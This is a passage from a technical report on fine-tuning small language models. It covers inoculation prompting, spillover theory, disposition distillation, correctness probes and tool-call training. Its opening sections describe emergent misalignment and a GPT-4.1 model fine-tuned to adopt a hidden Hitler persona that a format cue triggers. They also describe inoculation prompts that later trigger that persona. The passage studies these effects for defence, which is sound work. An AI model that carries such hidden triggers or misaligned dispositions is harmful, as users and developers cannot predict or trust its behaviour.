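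The effect also appeared with Qwen's default prompt. Models trained with the default prompt and tested with a plain "helpful assistant" prompt showed less emergent misalignment than models trained and tested with the plain prompt. Researchers who compare a model trained with the default prompt to one trained without it could therefore attribute to some other intervention a benefit that came only from the mismatch between training and test prompts.

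Riché and Warncke then replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, so that no exact string stayed constant. This usually restored the wanted behaviour, but in most set-ups it also brought back some of the unwanted behaviour. They conclude that conditionalization explains part of the benefit of inoculation, but they could not determine how much. They ran most conditions only once, and the Spanish-and-capitals set-up was an exception to the pattern because irrelevant prompts made the habits spread more.

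However, the content of the prompt does matter. Tan and colleagues compared a prompt describing subtly faulty code with a very similar placebo that didn't mention the faults, and only the first reduced emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports the same advantage over placebos in models with 6.9 billion parameters. Strong inoculation cut the share of misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, which would not have happened if the prompt acted only as a cue.

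In other models, the behaviour remained but appeared mainly under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset in which 90 answers, all in an unusual format, matched Hitler's biography. When asked its name in that format, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time. Inoculation with an instruction about playing unexpected characters nearly eliminated this in most training runs. But when the same instruction was used at test time, the rate rose to almost 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the persona, though rates varied widely between runs. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under close variants of that prompt.

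Dubiński and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bejjani on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, in which the prompts that best suppressed misalignment also triggered it most strongly when they appeared again. A provider that uses inoculation should therefore keep the training prompt out of its live system and test what happens if a customer types something similar.

### Why a local change spreads

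These experiments don't show whether better training could confine a change to the examples where it is wanted. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, under certain conditions, ordinary gradient descent can't do this.

A simple example is a model with two weights whose output is $f(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if a certain system prompt is present and $x_2$ is 1 if the question is about law. Suppose the only fine-tuning example has both features, and its output should rise by 2. Gradient descent changes the two weights equally, so each rises by 1. This fits the example perfectly, but so would any other pair of changes that adds up to 2. The output for a legal question without the system prompt then rises by 1, half of what the developer wanted. The output for a gardening question with the system prompt also rises by 1, though the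 developer wanted no change.

In a larger model, each fine-tuning example has a gradient, which is the direction in weight space that changes the output for that example fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights roughly within the space that these gradients span. Awasthi and colleagues define the overlap $\gamma$ by asking how strongly movement in that space affects some other set of inputs. For a model with a single output,

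$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(\nabla f(x)\cdot v)^2\big]$$

where $v$ runs over the directions of length 1 in that space and $x$ over the other inputs. If $\gamma$ is above zero, every direction available for fitting the examples also changes the outputs elsewhere. The main theorem then gives a minimum for the spillover:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(f_{\text{after}}(x) - f_{\text{before}}(x))^2\big] \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r_0\rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

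Here $\lVert r_0\rVert$ is the size of the model's error on the fine-tuning examples before training, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that the model's outputs on those examples can change when the weights move by a step of length 1, and $C$ is a fixed constant. A bigger correction on the examples forces a bigger change elsewhere, in proportion to the overlap.

The proof assumes squared-error loss, far fewer examples than weights, and gradient descent run until it fits the examples exactly. The examples' gradients must be clearly independent of one another. The initial error must be small enough, and the model smooth enough, that these gradients barely change during training.

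Awasthi and colleagues checked the result on small artificial models, including one with a single attention layer, and found that spillover rose with overlap. Penalising weight movement reduced it but did not prevent spillover. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* also reports that models whose weights have moved equally far can differ greatly in what they have lost. A low learning rate or a small adapter therefore does not guarantee that a change will stay local, as the earlier result with the rank-1 adapter suggested.

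In another experiment, Awasthi and colleagues found that spillover grew as the other inputs moved further from the training inputs. They increased the distance by making the input numbers larger, which automatically makes the change in output larger in a linear model. This may explain the apparent conflict with Li and colleagues, who measured distance by comparing the directions of a language model's activations, ignoring their size.

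The theorem covers squared error, but language models train on the logarithmic loss, and nobody has measured the overlap in one for the cases described here. The bound weakens as examples are added, because $\gamma$ depends on the least affected direction, so it may be almost uninformative for 10,000 conversations. It also concerns only the size of the change, which could be an improvement. The theorem makes spillover unsurprising, but a developer still has to find out where it occurred.

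### Testing with the cue present, absent and reworded

The first step is to look at the training data as the model receives it, after the template has added its text. Anything that appears in every example is a possible cue. Printing two of the 10,000 Qwen examples in this form would have shown the identity sentence.

The provider can then ask the same questions with the constant text in place, removed, and reworded in several ways. It should also give the same prompts to the original model, to separate the effects of fine-tuning from effects the prompt already had. Removing the text takes care because leaving Qwen's system prompt blank restores the default, which is how the experimenter mistook the triggered condition for a clean baseline.

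The set should include several close paraphrases and an instruction with the opposite meaning, since such an instruction triggered the persona in Dubiński and colleagues' models. Li and colleagues found that even meaningless changes can affect the results. They added random tokens to the end of each of the eight standard questions in 200 different ways and averaged 30 answers to each version. The harmfulness scores for the same question spanned an average of 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. An overall mean would hide this variation, so the provider should also report the score for the worst version. The provider should confirm that score with fresh answers, because the worst of 200 will partly reflect chance.

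The provider needs about 600 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 2% one at the 5% significance level. For rates of 0.41% and 0.04%, as in GPT-4o after its harmless retraining, it needs about 2,600 per condition.

If the rule on legal advice holds only under the exact training prompt, the provider can insert that prompt automatically every time, or retrain with many different system prompts. Riché and Warncke's results suggest that varied prompts will help the rule hold under new prompts, but may also spread any unwanted behaviour in the training data. Fixing the system prompt doesn't stop customers from supplying cues of their own. The coding prompt worked on GPT-4o by making an ordinary question look like the insecure-code data, and a customer who asks for an answer as a Python string may have the same effect. The test questions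 should therefore also imitate the formats and subjects of any training data that the provider has reason to distrust.

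## Training caution and self-checking into models under 2.5 billion parameters

The internet provider may also want its model to express uncertainty, for example about whether a contract allows early cancellation. Caution is harder to train and test than replying in German, which a program can check without any information about contracts. The right amount of caution depends on whether the answer is correct, and hedging every answer tells customers no more about which answers are reliable than never hedging.

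In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) of Tinman Lab, which builds on-device AI systems, tried to train seven dispositions into small models. These included admitting uncertainty, checking one's own work and persisting with a difficult task. Sadasivan defines a disposition as a stable tendency that appears across tasks and doesn't depend on how accurate the model is. The study covers five models of 0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters, but the fine-tuning results come from three of them and the results for each runtime method come from two.

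### Two gains that disappeared

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of larger ones. In Sadasivan's version, each training example passed through four stages. Kimi K2.5 supplied warmth and personality, GLM-5 supplied careful reasoning, and MiniMax M2.7 criticised the result. GLM-5 then standardised the format and added honest statements of uncertainty. Sadasivan used 1,085 of these examples to train an adapter for Qwen3-0.6B.

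The first tests showed large gains on two measures, but both gains disappeared when Sadasivan, who had drafted a paper around them, checked the results again before releasing it. In the first tests, the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, had risen by 15.3 percentage points. The score on an awareness test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the model showed appropriate uncertainty in 500 cases, had risen by 33.9 points.

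The first HumanEval test had cut off every answer at 512 tokens. Doubling the limit reversed the result:

| Token limit | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 14.6% | 29.9% | +15.3 |
| 1,024 | 36.0% | 28.0% | −8.0 |

Sadasivan blames the long reasoning that the fine-tuned model wrote before its code. But the limit seems to have mainly hurt the original model, whose score more than doubled with more room, while the fine-tuned model's score hardly changed. Under either explanation, the gain from fine-tuning disappeared. The 8-point loss is about 13 problems, so it could be partly or entirely due to chance.

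The awareness gain came from unequal scoring. The judge received different prompts for the two models, and it gave the fine-tuned model points for hedging phrases whether or not they fitted the question. With identical prompts and settings, the fine-tuned model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the original scored 12.39.

Sadasivan also tested whether the models could correct a wrong answer after a scripted user told them it was wrong. The original model did so 10.5% of the time and the fine-tuned model 7.5%. The fine-tuned model had learned to write phrases such as "let me reconsider", but it was no better at finding the right answer. Sadasivan doesn't report how many conversations the test included. If there were 200, the gap is six conversations, so the result is stronger evidence that training didn't help than that it did harm.

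Two larger models did worse on content. Qwen3-1.7B's score on a revised evaluation fell from 83.5% to 67.7% with an adapter on its attention layers, and to 62.8% with an adapter on all its layers. Sadasivan traced this to the training data, in which 89% of the teachers' responses were essays in English. The fine-tuned model often answered requests for code with an essay about code. This is a problem with the data, so the result provides little evidence about whether a 1.7-billion-parameter model can learn caution.

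The training data for Gemma 4 E2B were better. Sadasivan trained it on questions about French cooking, first with example answers and then with preferences between answers. For each of 100 test questions, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a checklist of three to five facts that a good answer should include. The original model included 45.2% of these facts and the fine-tuned model 37.9%, even though the training answers contained correct facts. The paper reports only content scores for Gemma and Qwen3-1.7B, so it isn't clear whether either model became more cautious in exchange.

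### Uniform style and varied content

Sadasivan's explanation is that style is cheaper to learn than content. Every training answer had a warm opening, structured headings and the same teaching manner, but each one contained different facts. Suppose that the gradient for example $k$ is the sum of a style part $s$, which all examples share, and a content part $c_k$. The average over $N$ examples is

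$$\bar g = s + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} c_k$$

If the content parts are equally long and point in unrelated directions, the average of N of them is $1/\sqrt{N}$ as long as one. For 1,085 examples that is about 1/33, while the style part keeps its full length, so the model learns the style first.

This simple account explains why training changes style quickly, but not why the model loses facts it already knew. Sadasivan suggests that training redirected attention towards stylistic features, so the model still stored the facts but could no longer retrieve them. He acknowledges that the evidence doesn't establish this.

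In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) separated learning a format from learning new facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained the model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. In the first one or two passes through the data, it learned the question-and-answer format and answered 93% of a separate set of known facts correctly. That accuracy fell to 78% as it then learned the new facts. This order fits Sadasivan's account, since the model learned the uniform format before the varied facts.

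But when Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, accuracy on the separate set stayed at 93%. On Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers, attention-only training raised factual accuracy from 82% to 86%. Sadasivan's adapter for Gemma also changed only attention layers, so redirected attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The added preference training or the long, uniform answers may explain the difference.

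Training on a teacher's style can also harm larger models. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, trained Qwen3-8B on programming solutions written by a 120-billion-parameter teacher, and its score on the programming benchmark OJBench fell from 18.8% to 8.7%. When the teacher wrote the parts that solved the problem and the student wrote the connecting phrases, such as "Okay, let's see", training on the mixed solutions raised the score to 25.4%. Their explanation, which differs slightly from Sadasivan's, is that an unfamiliar style is hard for an already trained reasoning model to learn, and learning it interferes with the useful part. The teachers' reasoning may also have been too complex for Sadasivan's student models. Li, Yue and colleagues, in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that 3-billion-parameter models learned better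 from shorter, simpler reasoning than from long reasoning or larger teachers.

### A tone of voice in a 1-billion-parameter model

If uniform style is easy to learn, fine-tuning should work well when the developer wants only a style. Marquardt and Brule (2025) tested such a case in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*. They wanted Llama 3.2 1B to answer in a conversational tone suited to a voice assistant.

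Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 10,000 questions and answers from Wikipedia passages and rephrased the answers conversationally. Marquardt and Brule measured the tone with the Flesch reading-ease score:

$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Short sentences and short words raise the Flesch score. The fine-tuned models were trained on up to 9,000 rephrased answers, each scoring at least 75. On the other 1,000 questions, an answer counted as conversational if it scored at least 60. The models without fine-tuning received a detailed system prompt asking for a spoken tone, one to four sentences, and a Flesch score above 60, while the fine-tuned models received a shorter prompt asking only for the tone. The table shows the percentage of conversational answers.

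| Model | Detailed prompt, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.1 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.4 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.6 | 97.6 |

The gap is too large to be chance, and the fine-tuned small model did much better than the prompted commercial ones. The paper also claims good results from only 100 examples, but for the Llama model these depended heavily on the settings. Across 18 combinations of adapter rank, learning rate and numerical precision, the share of conversational answers after 100 examples ranged from 23% to 95%, and it passed 90% in only three. With 1,000 examples and the model's original weights stored at 8-bit precision, all nine settings passed 91%. (Restack, the company that sponsored the study, sells software for deploying fine-tuned models.)

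The study offers much weaker evidence that the content survived. Marquardt and Brule compared each answer with its reference answer by converting both into vectors that represent their meaning. Similarity rose from 0.79 to 0.86 for the Llama model, but the reference answers were conversational too, so a change in tone could account for some of the rise. A wrong date would also barely lower the score. A checklist like Sadasivan's might have revealed lost facts that the score missed.

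The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of behaviour. A model should use a conversational tone in every answer, while whether it admits uncertainty or corrects a mistake should depend on the quality of the particular answer. The provider can reasonably expect a few thousand examples to teach its model to write short, friendly sentences. If the provider adds "I may be wrong about this" to some of those examples, the model may learn how often to write the phrase without learning when it is needed.

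### Damping attention heads

Since fine-tuning had failed, Sadasivan tried to change the model's behaviour at runtime without altering its weights. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens in its own way. Sadasivan looked for the heads whose activity differed most between correct and wrong answers, then multiplied their outputs by a factor below 1.

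None of the five variants clearly succeeded. In Gemma 4 E2B, damping the heads associated with uncertainty left the model's caution unchanged but lowered content quality by 7 points. Damping the heads associated with self-checking made the model check itself less. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, caution rose and fell irregularly as the damping changed, and in a rerun with a different random seed, it changed in the wrong direction.

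The fifth variant never reached the damping stage. Sadasivan ranked the heads in Qwen3.5-0.8B by the direction of their activity instead of its strength. The top heads appeared to separate correct from wrong answers well, but Sadasivan dismissed this because the two groups' average activity pointed in almost the same direction, with cosines of 0.96 to 0.998. High cosines don't rule out a useful difference. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, yet the sign of the second number tells them apart perfectly. A better reason to doubt the signal is that Sadasivan scored the direction on the same answers used to find it, which makes any separation look larger than it is.

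### A gate on the final hidden state

The last method was a gate that would add a hedge to answers that were probably wrong. Sadasivan first checked whether Gemma 4 E2B's normal answers to 100 cooking questions were correct and whether they sounded certain. An answer counted as correct if it included at least half of the facts on its checklist, and DeepSeek V3.2 judged whether it sounded certain.

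| | Sounded certain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53 | 5 |
| Wrong | 38 | 4 |

Gemma sounded certain in 91.4% of its correct answers and 90.5% of its wrong ones, so its tone was almost no help in telling them apart. With so few answers, a real difference of about 10 points is still possible. An answer with only one of four required facts also counted as wrong, even if everything in it was true, and a confident tone is less of a fault there. Overconfidence is common in small models, though, and *Second Guess* (2026) cites evidence that it generally declines as models get larger.

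The gate relied on a probe that read the final hidden state, the activations in the model's last layer at the last token of the answer. With $h$ for these activations, the probe learned weights $w$ and a constant $b$ for

$$p(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w\cdot h+b))}$$

To pass, the gate had to reach an AUC of at least 0.63 on new questions. It also had to make the model sound certain at least 15 percentage points less often when wrong than when right, and leave at least 70% of correct answers unhedged.

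AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac12 P(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5 on average. Sadasivan's probe scored 0.683 in cross-validation, so it ordered about 68% of pairs correctly. The gap in certainty was 34 points, more than twice the target.

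Cross-validation split the 100 answers into five groups and tested the probe on each group after training it on the other four. In each round, the test answers were kept out of training, but they came from the same set of questions as the training answers. If Gemma is good at sauces and bad at pastry, a probe can score above chance by recognising the topic, without detecting whether a particular answer is right. Its score then drops when the mix of questions changes.

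On 193 fresh prompts, the AUC was 0.516, with a margin of error of roughly 0.09 either way, which is consistent with guessing. The gap in certainty was 4 points.

Sadasivan describes the fresh prompts as coming from the same distribution, but Gemma answered only 28.5% of them correctly, compared with 58% of the originals. A lower success rate doesn't by itself reduce the AUC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of correct answers, but it does show that the new questions, or their checklists, were considerably harder. The gate therefore failed under a distribution shift of the kind that would occur in use. It might still have some value on questions like the originals, but even that is doubtful, because the cross-validated AUC on the original set was only 0.533 when Sadasivan replaced the checklist labels with a judge's ratings of factual accuracy.

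### The falsification procedure

Sadasivan now runs five tests before believing that a method of this kind works:

1. Cross-validate on the original data. A good score here only justifies further testing.
2. Have an independent generator write new prompts, judge the model's new answers in the same way, and test the existing probe on them.
3. Train and test a separate probe for every behaviour that the method is supposed to control.
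4. Average the hidden states from several layers, in case the signal isn't in the last one.
5. Repeat the main test on a model from a different family.

The gate failed every test after the first. In the third test, probes for the four dispositions scored between 0.44 and 0.52 on the fresh prompts. Sadasivan takes the scores below 0.5 as a sign that the probes had learned something irrelevant, such as topic or length, but with 193 prompts these scores could also be due to chance. Averaging four layers raised the AUC for factual correctness to 0.557, with a 13-point gap in certainty, just short of the target.

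The fifth test, on SmolLM2-1.7B, is almost uninformative because the model answered only nine of the 193 fresh prompts correctly. The measured AUC was 0.519, but with so few correct answers the margin of error is about 0.19 either way, so the true AUC could be well above the pass mark.

The second and fifth tests guard against believing a false success, while the third and fourth guard against giving up because the probe had the wrong target or layer. None of them would have caught the token limit in the HumanEval test, because a 512-token limit also cuts off answers to new prompts. A provider comparing two models should also count each model's unfinished answers and check that the judge's instructions are identical for both.

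The procedure can also miss a real signal if the probe has too little data. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained probes to predict which tokens a model would get badly wrong, beyond what the model's own confidence could predict. In a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the signal became clear only with about 450 to 600 training tokens for each dimension of the hidden state, or more than 400,000 in total. With fewer tokens, repeated runs gave nearly the same misleadingly low score. Sadasivan's probe had a different target and read whole answers, so the figure doesn't transfer directly, but 100 answers is very few. Carmichael also found the signal in Llama 3.2 1B but not in the 3-billion-parameter version.

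### Evidence from other tasks and larger models

Sadasivan's negative results come from one author and mostly from one domain, cooking, where other language models supplied the checklists and judgements. All the probes were linear, and no model had more than 2.3 billion parameters. Sadasivan acknowledges that results may differ for larger models or for tasks whose answers a program can verify.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) applied a linear probe to Qwen3-4B's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether the resulting program would pass its tests. Across 444 programming tasks, the probe's AUC was 0.881. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden state.

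But Di Cicco tested the probe on random splits of one dataset, which corresponds to the first of Sadasivan's five tests. The tasks also ranged from easy to hard, so the probe may have learned to recognise hard problems. Such a probe could still help a provider decide when to pass a task to a larger model, if it also worked on the provider's own tasks.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, found a signal that appears to carry over between datasets. In 12 models of 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, they used 50 labelled questions to find a direction in the hidden states that separated correct from incorrect answers. Directions from three different knowledge benchmarks agreed with one another, but on all three, the direction picked the right answer less often than the model's own output in every model. It usually did better than the output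 only on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. So a hidden state can contain information about correctness, but a gate that reads it may add little to the probabilities the model already produces.

Training can improve caution when its target reflects the model's own errors. A teacher's hedges show where the teacher is unsure, which may not be where a much smaller student goes wrong. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, instead had Qwen2.5-7B answer each training question several times and measured how much its answers varied. They converted this variation into an estimated probability of error, $u_{\text{cal}}$. The model then had to state its own estimate, $u$, for an answer it had already given, and reinforcement learning rewarded it with

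$$R = 1 - \max(0.05,\ |u-u_{\text{cal}}|)$$

On general-knowledge questions, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual error rates fell from 42.0% to 7.2%. On a maths dataset absent from training, it fell from 32.2% to 3.2%. The AUC on the maths questions rose only from 0.54 to 0.67, so the model improved much more at estimating how often it was wrong than at identifying which answers were wrong. Because the answers were fixed before this step, the training could not make them worse.

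The evidence is less encouraging for models trained to answer questions and judge their own answers at the same time. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) reports that in small models, changes that improved confidence estimates lowered accuracy, and that this trade-off was less noticeable in larger models. Size alone may not solve the problem. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports no consistent gain from training Qwen3-14B to decline questions, though a separately trained answer selector helped on one of two trivia datasets.

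## Tool calls and fixed output formats

A program can check at least part of a tool call, though no simple program can tell whether a hedge is justified. Suppose the internet provider lets its model test a customer's line. The model requests the test by writing a short text such as `{"tool": "test_line", "account": "48213"}` in JSON, a format of named fields that other programs can read. The provider's software reads the text and runs the test.

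To make a correct call, the model must decide correctly whether to call a tool, write valid syntax, and choose the right tool and arguments (here, the account number). Each of these can fail separately. The model might write valid JSON with the wrong account number, or start a line test when the customer only asked what a line test is.

### Two models with nearly the same score

*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) compares two Spanish cybersecurity models, VectraYX-600M (662 million parameters) and VectraYX-1B (1.1 billion). They share a design and tokenizer, and both are meant to open a tool call with the same special token. Their scores on the project's automatic tool-use benchmark were nearly the same, 0.660 for the smaller model and 0.650 for the larger. In ordinary use, the smaller model wrote working tool calls, but the larger one produced disconnected prose.

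The benchmark apparently gave credit for any reply that contained the expected tool's name. Santillana therefore ran a stricter check that required a well-formed call, using examples from the tool training data with their original instructions. The smaller model passed all six examples, usually with a sensible command that differed from the one in the training data. The larger model passed none of the four to six examples in each run.

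Santillana measured the probability that the larger model gave to the special token at the point where a call should begin. It was between 0.00001 and 0.0001, so the model was very unlikely to make a call. This first-token probe takes very little computation, and a developer could run it throughout training. However, the probe has to skip the line break that the smaller model habitually writes before its calls. Otherwise, it would measure an even lower probability for the smaller model than for the larger one.

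The larger model had received far more tool training, with a phase of about 6 billion tokens devoted to it and tool examples making up around 30% of the mix. The smaller model had seen only about 10 million tokens of instruction-style text, roughly 0.1% of its training data. But about 65% of its data was code and technical text, where brackets and quoted field names are common, while the larger model had trained mostly on web prose.

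Saved checkpoints show that the larger model could once write calls. At the earliest surviving checkpoint, it gave the special token a probability of 43% and wrote valid calls on three of five examples, though all three calls were exact copies of training answers. After another 12,000 training steps, mostly on prose, the probability was below one in a million.

Santillana suggests that the code-heavy data gave the smaller model its ability to write tool calls. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, amount of training and order of training data. Establishing the cause would require an experiment that varied only the share of code.

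### Repairing the larger model

Santillana then fine-tuned the larger model for 2,202 steps, which took about 3.3 hours on one rented graphics card. The data combined the tool examples with general conversations and reasoning about security. On 269 examples from the tool data, the pass rate for well-formed output rose from 10.0% to 95.9%. The 10.0% overstates the unrepaired model's ability to make tool calls, because only five of its outputs contained a readable call. Its other passes were probably on examples that needed no call.

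This result doesn't show that the model learned to use tools, because 98.8% of the repaired model's well-formed calls were exact copies of the training answers. Santillana therefore wrote 238 new prompts with vulnerability numbers, IP addresses and invented internet domains that were not in the tool data. Of these, 166 needed a call. The table shows the percentage of those prompts on which each model got each part right.

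| Part of the call | 600M | 1B before repair | 1B after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a call | 100.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 |
| Valid syntax | 99.4 | 0.6 | 100.0 |
| Right tool, if the syntax was valid | 77.6 | – | 71.7 |
| Right value copied from the prompt | 56.0 | – | 66.7 |
| Whole call right | 42.8 | 0.0 | 53.6 |

The row for copied values covers only the four tools with fixed argument fields. Training made the syntax almost always correct, but the repaired model still got nearly half of the calls wrong. For example, when a customer of the internet provider gives an account number, a model like this might write a correctly formatted request for the wrong account.

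Scoring errors nearly hid this result. The first version of Santillana's test accepted any non-empty argument, even one memorised from training. On the four tools with fixed fields, the smaller model scored 72.6% and the repaired model 65.2%. Once the test required the right value, the repaired model led by 54.1% to 47.4%. In a separate test, the scoring software silently deleted special tokens from the output and reported no calls in eight replies that each contained one.

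The figures for the repaired model come from a second run of the same recipe, because the original model was lost. The two runs did about equally well on a small set of early tests, which is some evidence that the repair is repeatable.

### When no call is wanted

The 100% score for opening a call is weak evidence about whether a model can decide when to use a tool, because a model that called one on every prompt would get the same score. The other 72 prompts needed an ordinary answer. On general security questions, the smaller model answered without a call 35% of the time and the repaired model 60%. On harder prompts, which mentioned a vulnerability or a shell command but asked only for an explanation, the smaller model gave a usable answer without a call 9% of the time and the repaired model 17%.

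Those two percentages are two and four prompts out of 23, some of them duplicates, so the difference between the models could easily be due to chance. Both rates are clearly very low, though. With either model, the internet provider would start a line test for almost anyone who asks how a line test works.

The unrepaired model passed 57% of the same 23 prompts because it almost never called a tool. A provider that reports only how often its model avoids unnecessary calls could therefore give its best score to a model that cannot call tools.

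More tool training can make a model worse at deciding whether to call a tool. In another experiment, Santillana fine-tuned the smaller model for 1,200 steps on tool examples and reasoning. Its rate of fully correct calls rose from 43% to 55%, but it now called a tool on 70 of the 72 prompts that needed none. Almost every reply in the tool data was a call, so the model had few examples of replying without one. Peng and colleagues avoided a similar problem with MOSAIC's refusals by using requests that the model should answer for half of the training examples.

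Adding ordinary conversations may not be enough. Santillana repeated the repair of the larger model with different data and learning rates. Every version learned the call format, but they answered between 38% and 58% of no-call prompts properly. At a low learning rate, the version trained with ordinary conversations did clearly better than one run without them, but only matched a second, which was stopped at 40% of its training and compared at the same point. The two runs without conversations differed only in their random seed, yet scored 39% and 57%. Most of the study's other results come from a single seed, so small differences between its models mean little. The natural examples to add would be questions that mention a tool's subject without needing the tool, which Santillana did not include in training.

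### How a mask builds a call

Constrained decoding can guarantee the syntax in code, without any training, by applying a token mask at every step. Suppose the provider's model has a vocabulary of only six tokens and an end marker, and a customer writes "My internet has been down since this morning." A valid call has an opening piece, one tool name and a closing piece. The option `none` means no tool is needed.

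| Step | The model's own probabilities | The mask allows | Probabilities after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Sure` 0.70, `{"tool":"` 0.25, others 0.05 | `{"tool":"` | `{"tool":"` 1.00 |
| 2 | `Sure` 0.50, `test_line` 0.30, `show_invoice` 0.10, `none` 0.10 | `test_line`, `show_invoice`, `none` | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| 3 | `"}` 0.90, others 0.10 | `"}` | `"}` 1.00 |

After the closing piece, the mask allows only the end marker. A small program tracks the current step and looks up which tokens may follow. Real tool names often take several tokens, so the program must also track which names still match the letters written so far.

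If $s$ is the text so far and $V_C(s)$ is the set of allowed tokens, the masked probability of token $v$ is

$$p_C(v \mid s) = \frac{p(v \mid s)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in V_C(s)]}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{u \in V_C(s)} p(u \mid s)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the token is allowed and 0 otherwise. At the second step, $Z$ is 0.5, so each allowed name doubles in probability.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, use this formula to show when a mask can't hurt. For a correct output $y^*$ that the mask permits,

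$$P_C(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \;\ge\; P(y^*)$$

because every $Z_t$ is at most 1. In the example, the unmasked model writes the correct call with probability $0.25 \times 0.30 \times 0.90$, or about 7%. The product of the three $Z$ values is about 0.11, so the masked probability is 60%. But the call to `show_invoice`, which is wrong, also rises, from about 2% to 20%. The mask removes malformed outputs and shares their probability among the valid ones, whether or not they are right.

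The proof assumes that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure. This is reasonable if a program has to read the answer, but a customer might accept a correct reply that begins with "Sure".

### Masks over tool names

In the toy example, the mask also affects whether the model calls a tool. If the developer leaves `none` off the list, every message triggers a line test or an invoice. Including `none` allows the model to output no call, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

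*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested how often small models make that choice. Each of 200 requests appeared twice, once with a suitable tool among ten candidates and once without one. The mask allowed only the ten tool names and "None". The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Lee replaced free generation of up to 256 tokens with a masked one-line answer.

| Model | No suitable tool, English | No suitable tool, Korean | Suitable tool, English | Suitable tool, Korean |
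|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −29.5 | −0.5 | +17.0 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −26.5 | −24.5 | +11.2 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | −8.8 | +1.5 | +59.6 | +62.7 |

The models chose the right tool more often in every case, but in four of the six they became clearly worse at declining. (The other two changes, −0.5 and +1.5, could be chance.)

Lee also tested stopping answers at the end of the first line without using the mask. Stopping early accounts for most of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain, 53.7 of the 59.6 points in English, probably because Lee scored an answer as wrong if it named several tools. In the smallest model, stopping early lowered the score on Korean requests with no suitable tool by 20.0 points, and adding the mask raised it by 19.5, so a developer who compared only the first and last set-ups would conclude that neither change mattered.

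In 545 of the 698 cases where the mask turned a wrong answer into a correct "None", the original output had contained no readable answer. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports the same trade-off in other models. A mask over tool names raised Qwen2.5-7B's tool-selection score on one benchmark from 49.5% to 78.1%. On another benchmark, it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score on requests with no suitable tool from 83.6% to 60.9%.

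A mask meant for the final answer can also block tool calls. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed that a working agent stopped calling its tools when its answers had to follow a JSON schema, a description of the permitted fields and their types. The model's tool calls start with an angle bracket, which can't begin valid JSON, so the schema's mask gave them zero probability. The researchers fixed this by letting the model call its tools without the mask and applying the schema in a second pass. Testing tool calls and JSON answers separately would not have revealed the problem.

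### A decision in one token

A mask can reduce a whole reply to a choice between two tokens. *Tiny-Critic RAG* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-1.7B as a gate in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. The gate reads the question and the documents, then writes a single token for "pass" or "fail". The mask blocks every other token. A larger model answers from the documents if they pass, and otherwise the system searches for better ones.

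The gate took 42 milliseconds per question, while GPT-4o mini took 785 for the same check. Wu and colleagues measured how well each recognised bad documents using the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of bad cases that were caught. The gate scored 0.912 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.934.

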